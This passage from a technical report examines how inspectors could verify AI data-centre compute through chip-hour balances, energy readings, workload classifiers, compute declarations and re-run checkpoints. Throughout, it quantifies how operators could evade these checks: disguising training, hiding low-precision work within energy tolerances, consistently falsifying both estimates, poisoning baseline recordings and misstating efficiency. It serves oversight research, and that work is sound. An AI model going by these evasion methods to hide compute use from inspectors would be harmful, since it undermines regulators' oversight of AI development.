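Kimpson and colleagues tested whether an operator could exploit this uncertainty. An inspector who wants to avoid false alarms must accept any energy total that an honest run could produce. The operator can therefore run its declared work on data that take little energy to process and use the rest of the accepted total for hidden work.

In each 10-second test, an honest run performed a fixed number of 16-bit operations on data that took more energy to process, then idled. The cheating run performed the same number on data that took less energy and filled the idle time with hidden 8-bit operations until its energy use matched the honest run's. All the cheating runs passed. In the most successful one, the declared work took up 21.6% of the chip's capacity and the hidden work 41%.

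A formula gives the most that any such cheat could hide. Let u be the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses, and measure hidden work in the same unit, the number of 16-bit operations the chip could perform at full speed. Then

hidden work ≤ u × (e_high − e_low)/e_hidden + idle range/(e_hidden × peak speed).

Here e_high and e_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, 2.19 and 1.10 picojoules, and e_hidden is the lowest extra energy for a hidden operation, 0.51 picojoules. The idle range is 41 W, because an idle A100's power draw depends on its state. With a peak speed of 3.12 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, the limit is 2.14u + 0.26.

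The hidden work must also fit into the time left free by the declared work. Since 8-bit operations run twice as fast, this second limit is 2(1 − u). The two limits meet at u = 0.42, where the hidden work is 1.16 times the chip's capacity. Nobody has shown that a real program can reach this level, so the most work that could be hidden on this chip is between 0.41 and 1.16 times its capacity.

The ceiling falls as the inspector learns or assumes more:

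| What the inspector knows or assumes, cumulatively | Hidden work that energy cannot rule out |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% of capacity |
| The energy of the declared work, from running it again at the same clock speed | 34% |
| Hidden operations cost at least as much as those of a real 8-bit language model | 7.1% |
| The chip's idle power is that of a chip in use, not a cold one | 5.9% |

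The second row depends on knowing the clock speed. Without it, rerunning the work leaves the ceiling near 100%. Kimpson and colleagues know of no deployable way to read the clock independently, though they suggest that an antenna beside the rack might work. The third row excludes operations on zeros, which use little energy but compute nothing. It relies on tests of only two versions of one part of a model, so other useful work might use less energy. All four rows assume a perfect meter. Kimpson and colleagues also leave open how to extend the ceiling to a whole site, where an operator can choose how to spread its declared work across thousands of chips.

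### Telling training from inference

An inspector may only need to know what kind of work a chip is doing. This is the case in option C, which compares measurements with the pattern expected from the declared work. Researchers published several tests of this in 2026, all of which included attempts to disguise training.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips already report once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around a chip's power cables. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated a meter for a whole site. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) also used a current probe,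 but recorded only permitted work and treated anything different as suspicious.

| Study | Hardware and sample | Main result | Hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | 9 chip models, 1,404 runs | 98.2% accuracy | 43% detected |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1 H200, 1,610 five-second recordings, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy on ordinary work | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
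| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated site, five-minute recordings | At least 96% detected with 1% false alarms | 27% detected in five minutes, at least 87% over a day |
| Kimpson | 1 H200, 23.4 hours | At least 99.9% of five-second windows detected | Same, but no disguise adapted to the test |

In the first two studies, the disguise that was hardest to detect mixed inference with training and updated only a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Memory speed limits a full update, which causes a short dip in power. The smaller update makes the dip shorter, and Gargiulo and Kulp added a rule specifically to detect it. Their four disguises slowed training by 28–69%.

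The simulated site meter relies on a different pattern. When many chips train one model together, they alternate about once a second between computing at high power and exchanging results at lower power. Meta reported that such synchronised changes could swing a site's power by tens of megawatts. Kimpson and colleagues' program tracks this rhythm even when its frequency drifts, but it needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. Only extreme variation in the amount of work per step hid the rhythm. In small experiments, training with such variation took 93–267% more computation to reach the same result. The simulation did not include a battery large enough to smooth the load completely. The program can also misidentify other machinery with a similar rhythm as training.

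Kimpson's approach needs no examples of cheating, but it depends on recordings that contain only permitted work. An operator that secretly trains while the inspector makes these recordings can prevent the test from detecting training. Adding 18 windows of training to the 340 used to set the alarm threshold completely hid one kind of disguised training and caused no false alarms. A nuclear inspector faces the same problem if the operator is already stealing material while the inspector estimates the plant's normal losses.

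False alarms are another obstacle at scale. Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted activity, all but half an hour of which was idling. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The inspector would have to combine evidence from many chips before acting, and nobody has yet tested this on a real cluster.

Rahman and Tajdari cover by far the widest range of hardware, but they use the least secure sensor. Their results assume that the operator cannot alter the chips' own readings, which existing chips do not guarantee. The external probes avoid this weakness, but both experiments with them used a single H200.

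### Where to put the meters

For 10,000 chips in servers of eight, the options compare roughly as follows:

| | Whole site | Server or rack | Individual chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devices | A few | Up to 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Other equipment in the reading | Cooling, networks, ordinary processors | Fans, ordinary processors, chip links | Very little |
| Intrusion | Access to the supply cables | Access to the server rooms | Access to the inside of each server |

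Baker and colleagues expect finer measurements to have smaller errors, but think precise meters for individual chips may require a redesigned server with a device between each chip and its power supply. Fast readings can also expose secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which researchers reconstructed the design of AI models from physical emissions. A site meter reveals much less, and utility records even less. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a steady 10 MW load does not identify a building as an AI data centre, and that an operator can avoid the utility's records by generating its own power.

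Server meters look like the best compromise, with a site meter to check them. The energy entering the site should equal the energy used by the servers, cooling and other equipment, so an unlisted server would show up as a surplus on the site meter. With the errors assumed earlier, a surplus of 144 MWh in a month could not be distinguished from error. That is enough to run about 290 hidden chips at 700 W, or 3% of the site, before counting their cooling.

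### Idle chips, busy chips and the balance

Energy readings are most useful for checking that chips are idle when the operator says so, which is how the chip-hour balance already uses them. Kimpson and colleagues measured an idle A100 drawing between 63 and 96 W, compared with its power limit of 400 W. If the operator declares no work, their formula allows hidden operations equal to 26% of the chip's capacity in the worst case. This figure falls to about 5% if the hidden work is as energy-intensive as the language model they measured, and to about 1% if the inspector also measures the idle power directly.

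For a busy chip, energy data does little to tighten the upper bound on computation that an inspector already has from chip-hours and peak speed. An A100 running at 400 W draws about 337 W more than its lowest idle power. At 0.51 picojoules per operation, that would be enough for 6.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, slightly more than the chip's peak 8-bit speed. A separate balance in operations, as in option B, is weaker still unless the inspector can rerun the declared work and verify the clock speed.

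## Checking a declared amount of training compute

Chip-hours and electricity readings cover everything a site does, but legal limits on training usually apply to a single model, for which the operator reports one number, its declared training compute. The easiest check is to compare that number with the operator's other disclosures about the model to see whether they are consistent.

### Two estimates of the same run

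The first standard estimate starts from the hardware:

training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation.

The second starts from the model. A language model consists of adjustable numbers called *parameters*, and it learns from text that the developer has cut into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. In a *dense* model, every parameter helps to process every token. The forward pass takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition, and the backward pass takes about four. This gives

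training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula counts only the active ones.

Meta published enough about its model Llama 3.1 405B to work out both estimates. According to its paper, the model has 405 billion parameters and trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so the second formula gives

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ = 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

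The paper also reports that Meta used up to 16,384 H100 chips at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 38–43%. The model card, a data sheet that Meta released with the model, puts the training time at 30.84 million chip-hours, or 78 days for the full cluster. An H100 can perform 9.89 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations a second. At an MFU of 41%, the first formula gives

30.84 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.41 = 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

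The hardware estimate is 19% higher than the one from the simple model formula, partly because the formula leaves out the operations that relate each token to the ones before it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP for a count that includes them. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from hours the chips spent restarting after failures.

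Utilisation is the hardest input to check, and a poor guess can badly distort the result. For example, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume 50% utilisation for an unnamed language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, and arrive at 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. By the formula that uses parameters and training tokens, the model would have needed 108 trillion tokens to reach that total. The largest number listed for any other model is 36 trillion. If this model had trained on 36 trillion tokens, its utilisation would have been about 16%.

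### What the EU requires

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer, here the operator, must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. Because companies allocate chips well in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain how it was made.

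Operators may use any method that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. An honest operator could therefore estimate 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the EU threshold of 10²⁵, but use 1.28 × 10²⁵ and have no reason to notify anyone until it noticed the error. The margin matters less far above the threshold, because the duties are the same at 2 × 10²⁵ as at 4 × 10²⁵. It would matter much more in an agreement that capped total compute. For a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, 30% is 3 × 10²⁶, or thirty runs at the EU threshold.

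The margin allows for honest error but gives the Commission no way to recognise a false figure. According to the guidelines, the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model, and require changes or a recall. Since 2 August 2026 it has also been able to impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the EU AI Office, which enforces these rules for the Commission, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. The operator supplies the answers to such requests. An evaluation gives the Commission its own data, but this data covers what the model can do rather than how much computation went into it.

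### Comparing the two estimates

Erben and colleagues propose that operators report both estimates so that the regulator can compare them. In a sample of 23 models, the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. Earlier work they cite found that the estimates usually agree within a factor of 2. A significant gap could prompt a closer look, but they call a gap evidence of non-compliance only if it is implausibly large (more than tenfold). For the legal threshold, they would use the geometric mean of the two figures, which is the square root of their product.

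Suppose an operator reports one estimate truthfully and divides the other by g. The geometric mean is then the true value divided by √g. With g just under 10, the official figure is about 32% of the truth, and a run of 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP passes as one below 10²⁵. An annex to the same study recommends the harmonic mean instead, which lies closer to the smaller figure and so gives the operator more room:

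| Largest gap accepted | Largest run that passes as 10²⁵ FLOP (geometric mean) | Largest run that passes as 10²⁵ FLOP (harmonic mean) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2.8 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 3.2 × 10²⁵ | 5.5 × 10²⁵ |

The middle row sets the limit two standard deviations above the average gap, as a nuclear inspector might. A limit of ten looks far too high by comparison. However, 23 models are a small sample, and all of them come from developers who chose to publish their figures. A regulator could also close this loophole by using the larger of the two estimates instead of a mean.

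But an operator willing to falsify one estimate can falsify both. If Meta had wanted to hide the size of its run, it could have reported 4 trillion tokens and 6.8 million chip-hours. The two formulas would then have given 9.7 × 10²⁴ and 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which differ by only 2%, whereas the honest figures differ by 19%. The test cannot detect this at any threshold, so it sets no upper limit on how much an operator can under-report.

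Unlike the D statistic, this comparison includes no measurement by the inspector, so it is more like checking whether a plant's ledger adds up. It is worth doing because it catches mistakes and careless lies, and each further detail the regulator asks for must be consistent with the rest. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison cannot detect fraud and that direct verification would require access to the hardware. They suggest a third estimate based on the energy used in training, but the energy figure would normally come from the operator too.

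The regulator can roughly estimate a language model's training compute from its test results, without the operator's records, because a model's errors on new text fall fairly predictably as training compute rises. Erben and colleagues propose investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. But a developer with better data or algorithms would get the same result honestly, so the regulator could mistake skill for dishonesty, as it could with utilisation in the chip-hour balance.

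### What counts as training compute

Operators can also honestly report different totals for the same work. Suppose the chips execute 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations, but a third of these repeat earlier calculations to save memory. The European Commission lets operators leave out such repeats, so this operator may declare 10²⁵ FLOP. However, the Commission's guidelines do not specify which kind of utilisation to use in the hardware formula. An operator that used hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) instead of MFU would calculate 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and conclude that it had to notify the Commission.

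A developer could also use the exemption as an excuse for excess compute. But running every forward pass twice would bring the total to only 1.33 × 10²⁵ operations, so an inspector who measured 1.5 × 10²⁵ would still need an explanation for the other 1.7 × 10²⁴.

Synthetic data can make a bigger difference. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, selected from 10 trillion that another model of the same size generated. The training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Generating a token requires only a forward pass, at two operations per parameter, but generating all 10 trillion takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including the discarded part, so the total is just above 10²⁵ FLOP. If the data is publicly accessible, the total is 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the Commission exempts such data on the grounds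 that it may be impossible to distinguish from other public data.

Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data that other models could reuse, although they note that the AI Act lists synthetic data generation among the activities to include. They would count the compute used to generate data that is useful only to the model being trained. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP and learning from it only about 10¹¹, so an estimate that counted only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total.

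*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes counting nearly everything a developer spends on a project. It argues that developers will otherwise move work into exempt activities. One of its examples is *distillation*, in which a new model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The Chinese company DeepSeek put the direct development cost of its model V3 at less than $6 million, but this excluded the cost of the teacher, R1. The paper would exempt free, open resources from other developers and work that only reduces risks to society. A model or dataset that the developer itself released recently, say in the previous six months, would still count.

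The table applies the three sets of rules to an invented project in which a private teacher model writes reusable training data for a new model:

| Activity | FLOP | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training the new model, each operation counted once | 8 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Counts | Counts |
| Repeating forward passes to save memory | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | Exempt | Exempt if utilisation means MFU | Counts |
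| Generating private synthetic data | 3 × 10²⁴ | Counts | Exempt | Counts |
| Training the teacher | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| Failed experiments | 4 × 10²⁴ | Exempt | Exempt | Counts |
| Total | | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8 × 10²⁴ | 3.0 × 10²⁵ |

The choice of rules can change the declared total by a factor of almost four, far more than the Commission's 30% error margin. The narrower rules follow from the purpose of the threshold, which is to identify the most capable models. A failed experiment may teach the staff something but does not make the model more capable. The broad rule is harder to exploit, but it leaves some questions open, such as which model's total should include an experiment that helped develop three models. Casper and colleagues accept that some cases will remain unclear. Even their exception for safety work is contentious because safety techniques can also make a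 model more capable, as Erben and colleagues point out.

An inspector who has to balance the chip-hours needs a record of all these activities, whatever the legal definition. Otherwise an operator could explain a forbidden training run as a failed experiment that it did not have to report. Casper and colleagues propose itemised reports that an auditor can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. The operator could list everything in such a report, and the regulator could then subtract whatever the law exempts.

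### Records outside the operator's control

Erben and colleagues suggest using cloud companies' records to check both what kind of work a customer did and how much. A customer who used thousands of chips with fast connections between them continuously for weeks was probably doing a large training run.

Suppose a cloud company had supplied the 30.84 million chip-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. They would yield at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, with every chip running at peak speed. To declare less than 10²⁵ FLOP, the operator would have to claim an MFU of about 9% or less, well below the 20–60% that Erben and colleagues give as typical for language models. Within the typical range, the run took between 2.2 × 10²⁵ and 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The company's records therefore leave the exact total uncertain by a factor of three but still show that the run crossed the 10²⁵ threshold. An operator that reached 41% could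 hide at most about half of its compute by claiming an MFU within the typical range, whereas there was no such limit when it supplied all the figures itself.

The operator could still claim that most of the chip-hours went to other work, but it would then have to account for that work in the chip-hour balance. It could also split a run among several cloud companies, so that no single company's records show all of it. Some developers own their data centres or belong to the same group as their cloud company. Checking is also harder for the EU because about three quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore consider a voluntary scheme, in which developers request the records from their cloud companies and submit them as proof of compliance.

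A developer's spending on a training run is also useful evidence of how much compute it used. Casper and colleagues recommend separate legal thresholds for cost and compute, partly so that each can be used to check the other. Erben and colleagues equate 10²⁵ FLOP with roughly $7 million. At that price, a run of 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $27 million, and a developer that declared only 10²⁵ FLOP would have to explain the other $20 million.

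In an older proposal, made by Yonadav Shavit in 2023, AI chips would occasionally log a hash of the model weights (the parameters) they are working on. The developer would keep full snapshots of the weights, and inspectors would later read the logs of a random sample of chips. Each hash would have to match a snapshot from a declared training run. If a tenth of the chips' training time went to an undeclared run, 29 randomly chosen log entries would have a 95% chance of including at least one from that run. Unlike comparing two estimates, this would catch an operator whose paperwork was consistent. However, it only works if the operator cannot tamper with the chips and inspectors know where they are. Erben and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the technology was not yet available.

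### Re-running parts of the training

Snapshots also let an inspector repeat some of the work. Baker and colleagues distinguish two properties to establish. A declaration is *faithful* if running the declared work produces the claimed results, which the inspector can test by re-execution. It is *unique* if the operator could not, in practice, have produced the declaration without doing the work.

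The operator divides the run into segments and saves a checkpoint at the end of each. Before the inspector chooses any segments, the operator commits to its records, for example by handing over a hash of every checkpoint and of the data used in between. The inspector then picks segments at random. For each one, it loads the starting checkpoint onto trusted chips, runs the declared code on the declared data, and compares the result with the next checkpoint.

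The sampling formula for falsified nuclear records applies directly. Suppose the run has 10,000 segments, of which 100 are false, and the inspector recognises every false segment it re-runs. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, it has to check

n ≈ 10,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/100)) ≈ 295 segments.

The number depends heavily on how many segments are false:

| False segments out of 10,000 | Segments to check for 95% detection |
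|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 |
| 100 | 295 |
| 10 | 2,589 |
| 1 | 9,500 |

Random sampling is therefore likely to catch widespread falsification but likely to miss a single false segment. This matters for under-reporting because a declaration that leaves out a long stretch of training may have only one gap. The inspector can look for gaps with less computation by comparing all neighbouring checkpoints and re-running any segment in which the weights changed unusually fast. The inspector also has to check that the first checkpoint is an untrained model and not the product of an earlier, undeclared run.

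Re-running 295 of 10,000 segments repeats about 3% of the work. For Llama 3.1 405B, that would take about 910,000 chip-hours, or 38 days on 1,000 trusted chips of the same kind. The operator would also have to store 10,000 copies of the weights, along with other data needed to resume training. At two bytes per parameter, each copy takes up 810 gigabytes, so the weights alone need 8.1 petabytes. The hardest part may be making both sides confident that the trusted chips neither falsify results nor leak the operator's code and data, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order".

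### How exact a match to demand

Rerunning an honestly reported segment may not reproduce its result exactly. Chips round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. With four significant digits, 1,000 + 0.4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 still gives 1,000. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 1,000 gives 1,000.8, which rounds to 1,001. These differences carry into the next training step and can grow. Shorter segments are therefore easier to compare, but they require more checkpoints.

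Baker and colleagues therefore ask only whether the results are *approximately* reproducible. The inspector has to choose a tolerance, which involves the same trade-off as the threshold for MUF. To keep an honest operator's overall chance of a false alarm at 5% across 295 independent checks, the inspector needs a tolerance at which each check wrongly fails only 0.017% of the time. If that tolerance is so wide that the inspector recognises only half of the false segments it re-runs, it has to check about 590 segments instead of 295.

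Developers can prevent some of this variation. In September 2025, engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times, with deliberate randomness switched off, and got 80 different answers. The answers differed mainly because the order of the server's calculations depended on how many requests it was handling at once. After the engineers rewrote the software to keep that order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, although the model ran more slowly. The experiment tested inference on one system. Training across thousands of chips involves many more additions whose order can vary, and a trusted cluster may not have exactly the same hardware as the original.

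Exact reproduction would let an inspector set the tolerance to zero, but someone might still fabricate records that pass when re-run even though the operator never did the declared work. Baker and colleagues propose additional constraints on the code, data and checkpoints to rule this out, but they list detecting such fabrications as an open research problem. Compute accounting makes fabrication harder by limiting the compute available for it to roughly what the declared work would have taken.

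## The balance test applied to a large data centre

Re-running segments checks the work that an operator declares. To look for undeclared work, an inspector can test the chip-hour balance in the same way as a plutonium balance. This section uses an invented site with 100,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and a balance period of 90 days. The inspector has 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours to account for. At 40% utilisation, these would yield 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

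### One hidden run

Suppose the operator secretly trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU threshold. At 40% utilisation this takes 6.9 million chip-hours, which is 3.2% of the total, or about 3,200 chips running for the whole period. With a false alarm probability of 5%, the detection probability is again Φ(μ/σ − 1.645), where μ is now the number of hidden chip-hours.

Nobody has measured σ for a real site. The nearest figure comes from Dean and Larsen, who hope that auditing could hold the error to about 6%. If σ is 5% of the total, or 10.8 million chip-hours, μ/σ is 0.64 and the inspector detects the run 16% of the time. If σ is 1%, μ/σ is 3.2 and the detection probability is 94%. A hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take almost a third of the site's chip-hours, and the inspector would be nearly certain to detect it at either value of σ.

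The largest sites are probably bigger than this one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts the largest training runs at probably more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and David Sacks's criticism of the 10²⁵ cutoff implies about 10²⁷ for leading models. Training a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in 90 days would take about 320,000 of the example chips. The table gives detection probabilities for three sizes of site:

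| Chips at the site | 10²⁵ FLOP, σ = 5% | 10²⁵ FLOP, σ = 1% | 10²⁶ FLOP, σ = 5% | 10²⁶ FLOP, σ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 16% | 94% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 320,000 | 7% | 26% | 64% | over 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 6% | 9% | 16% | 94% |

The example chip is about as fast as an H100. Half as many chips at twice the speed would give the same results, because only the hidden run's share of the site's capacity matters. As at the large reprocessing plant, the dangerous amount stays fixed while the total grows.

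The operator can also shrink the hidden run's share by running it more efficiently. If using 8-bit numbers doubles the run's speed, 10²⁵ operations take only 3.5 million chip-hours. At the site with 100,000 chips and a σ of 1%, the probability of detection falls from 94% to 49%. The inspector should therefore base μ on the most efficient hidden run it considers possible, not on the site's average utilisation.

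### Spreading the run over a year

An operator that can wait may spread the same run over four balance periods, using about 800 chips at a time. The inspector's best reply is again to test the sum of the four balances, but this sum is much less precise at a data centre than at a plutonium plant.

In nuclear material accounting, the errors of the intermediate stocktakings cancel when the balances for successive periods are added. A data centre has no stocks to carry over, so this cancellation does not occur. If the errors in the four periods are independent, their variances add, and σ for the year is twice the one-period figure. If the same error recurs in every period, σ for the year is four times the one-period figure.

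| | σ = 5% in each period | σ = 1% in each period |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run in one period, tested alone | 16% | 94% |
| Run spread over four periods, independent errors | 9% | 49% |
| Run spread over four periods, shared error | 7% | 20% |

The last row is probably the most realistic, since a wrong figure for the chips' peak speed or the operator's efficiency stays wrong until someone corrects it. All four periods look alike to the inspector, so under the formula the operator's best plan is to do a quarter of the run in each.

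However, a secret model that takes a year to train may be well behind the leading models when it is finished. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. Falling behind matters to an operator that wants to overtake its rivals, but much less to one that wants a particular dangerous capability.

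### What the efficiency gap is worth

A σ of 1% or 5% describes errors that vary around a known average, so it does not account for an operator misstating its own efficiency. Suppose all the chips at the example site are active and the operator again claims an MFU of 40% but reaches 50%. It then has 43.2 million chip-hours left for secret work every 90 days, enough for 7.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or nearly eight runs at the EU threshold.

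The inspector might try to include this uncertainty in σ. Suppose it assumes an MFU of 50% and treats every true value between 40% and 50% as equally likely. Honest sites would then leave between 0% and 20% of their hours unexplained, with a standard deviation of about 6%. To keep false alarms at 5%, the inspector would set the threshold at 19% of hours.

The operator knows its own MFU. If that MFU is 50%, its honest work leaves nothing unexplained, and it can secretly use almost 19% of the site's hours, or 7.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with no chance of an alarm. The normal formula gives a 95% chance of detecting a loss of that size because it treats the MFU as random. The detection probabilities in the tables therefore hold only if the inspector has established the MFU by some other means.

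Energy readings would not close the gap. The lowest limit on hidden work that Kimpson and colleagues calculated was 5.9% of capacity. Nobody has shown that this limit applies to the example site, but even if it did, it would allow 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of hidden work in 90 days.

### Deterrence with compute values

Assume now that the inspector has settled the efficiency question and that σ covers the remaining error. The game between operator and inspector needs only μ/σ and the payoffs. With the payoffs used for the plutonium plant (b = 1, h = 0.2, a = 0.5 and e = 0.2), a hidden run of 10²⁵ FLOP in one period gives these results:

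| σ | μ/σ | Alarm if unexplained chip-hours exceed | False alarm probability α | Detection probability | Diversion probability q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.64 | 6.2 million | 28% | 53% | 25% |
| 1% | 3.2 | 6.9 million | 0.07% | 50% | 0.2% |

With σ at 1%, the inspector can deter the run with almost no burden on honest operators. With σ at 5%, an honest site would have a 74% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of independent quarterly tests. If the operator can spread the run over a year and the error is shared, α rises to 48% and q to 29%, the same q as for the inspector that raised alarms at random in the earlier example.

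An inspector could instead keep α at 5% and rely on heavier penalties. With σ at 5%, the penalty would have to be at least 5.4 times the operator's gain from an undetected run. With σ at 1%, 0.07 times the gain would be enough. Lowering α to 1% raises these multiples to about 21 and 0.23.

Avenhaus and Zamir assume that only the full amount is worth diverting, which fits compute poorly. A bomb requires a minimum amount of plutonium, but half of a training run's compute may still produce a model that is only somewhat weaker. The operator can therefore trade off the size of the hidden run against the risk of detection, and the inspector has no natural value to use for μ.

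### How much compute is significant

A significant quantity is the smallest hidden amount that would defeat the agreement's purpose, so it depends on what that purpose is. The legal limit is the simplest choice for μ, but it defines what operators may do and isn't necessarily a significant quantity.

If states want to stop anyone from building a model with a particular dangerous capability, the significant quantity is the least compute that could produce such a model. This amount falls as developers find better methods. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. A regulator would have to keep lowering its threshold, and in time someone could train a dangerous model on a cluster too small for inspectors to monitor.

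The estimates differ partly because they measure different things:

- Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, finds a factor of about 1.6 a year when the amount of data and the size of the model stay fixed.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a factor of 2 to 6, based on a study from 2024.
- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites a factor of 3.22, with a 90% interval from 1.54 to 6.75. This comes from the falling price of running models that reach a fixed score on a science test, after an adjustment for cheaper hardware.
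- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, compares the models that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. It arrives at a factor of 60 by giving some levels more weight than others, and at 16 by taking the median.

Suppose that 10²⁵ FLOP is significant today and that the example site does not change. After one year, with σ at 1% and α at 5%, the inspector's position would be:

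| Yearly fall in compute needed | Significant quantity after one year | Chance of detecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6-fold | 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 64% |
| 3.22-fold | 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 26% |
| 6-fold | 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 13% |
| 16-fold | 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP | 7% |
| 60-fold | 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP | 6% |

Even the slowest of these rates lowers the inspector's chance of detection by 30 percentage points in a year. To keep it at 94% with the 3.22-fold rate, the inspector would have to reduce σ from 1% to 0.31%. At the 60-fold rate, 54 chips could do the hidden run in 90 days after one year, and a single chip could do it in about 80 days after two. A material balance of a large site would then be almost irrelevant, since an operator could do the run on a few chips elsewhere.

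If states mainly want to stop a rival from getting ahead, the significant quantity could instead be a fixed fraction of the largest permitted run, because overtaking the leading models still takes a very large run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes progress among the leading models mostly to compute, which grew by a factor of nearly 5,000 over the period it studied. Algorithmic advances shared across the industry contributed a factor of 7.5. The compute needed fell most at modest levels of capability, by a factor of up to 8,000. If an agreement holds the largest permitted run constant, the fraction would still have to shrink as methods improve.

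The same paper also finds that some developers need up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach a given capability. An inspector that sets the significant quantity for an average developer will set it far too high for the most efficient one. The IAEA faces a milder version of this choice when it sets the significant quantity for plutonium.

Material balance accounting can be only part of the remedy. Barnett thinks that governments that want to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably have to restrict some research as well as training, although verifying such restrictions would be hard. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* stresses that much depends on the rate of progress. If it is fast enough, then shortly after leading models can help novices develop biological weapons, novices will have enough compute to train such models themselves.

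Given these uncertainties, an inspector might begin by calculating how large a hidden run the balance can reliably detect. At α = 5%, it detects a hidden run of 3.29σ 95% of the time. For the example site, that is 1.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP with σ at 1% and 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP with σ at 5%. If the parties consider a smaller run dangerous, they need a better balance or another method. This approach is more honest than setting the significant quantity to match what the available instruments can detect.

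No version of the balance test can reliably detect violations of a rule against *running* a dangerous model. Barnett notes that training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 chips, but only a few are needed to run it afterwards. One server with eight chips uses 0.008% of the example site's chip-hours in 90 days. Even with σ at 1%, that server would barely raise the probability of an alarm above the false-alarm rate.

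### Are totals the right thing to check?

In the working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects to relying on totals, such as a model's training compute or the split between training and inference. Cankaya expects them to be insufficient against covert development or deployment. They are also of little help in checking compliance with rules that states may want, such as requiring approval before anyone deploys a model, banning particular uses, or requiring models to reason in text that people can follow.

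Cankaya considers the hardest violation to detect to be using an approved model for a forbidden purpose. An operator might declare that it is using 1,000 chips to answer customers' questions while using them to run a covert influence campaign with the same model. The chip-hours, operations and power draw could all match the declaration. The balance would then be zero, and a smaller σ would not help to detect the violation.

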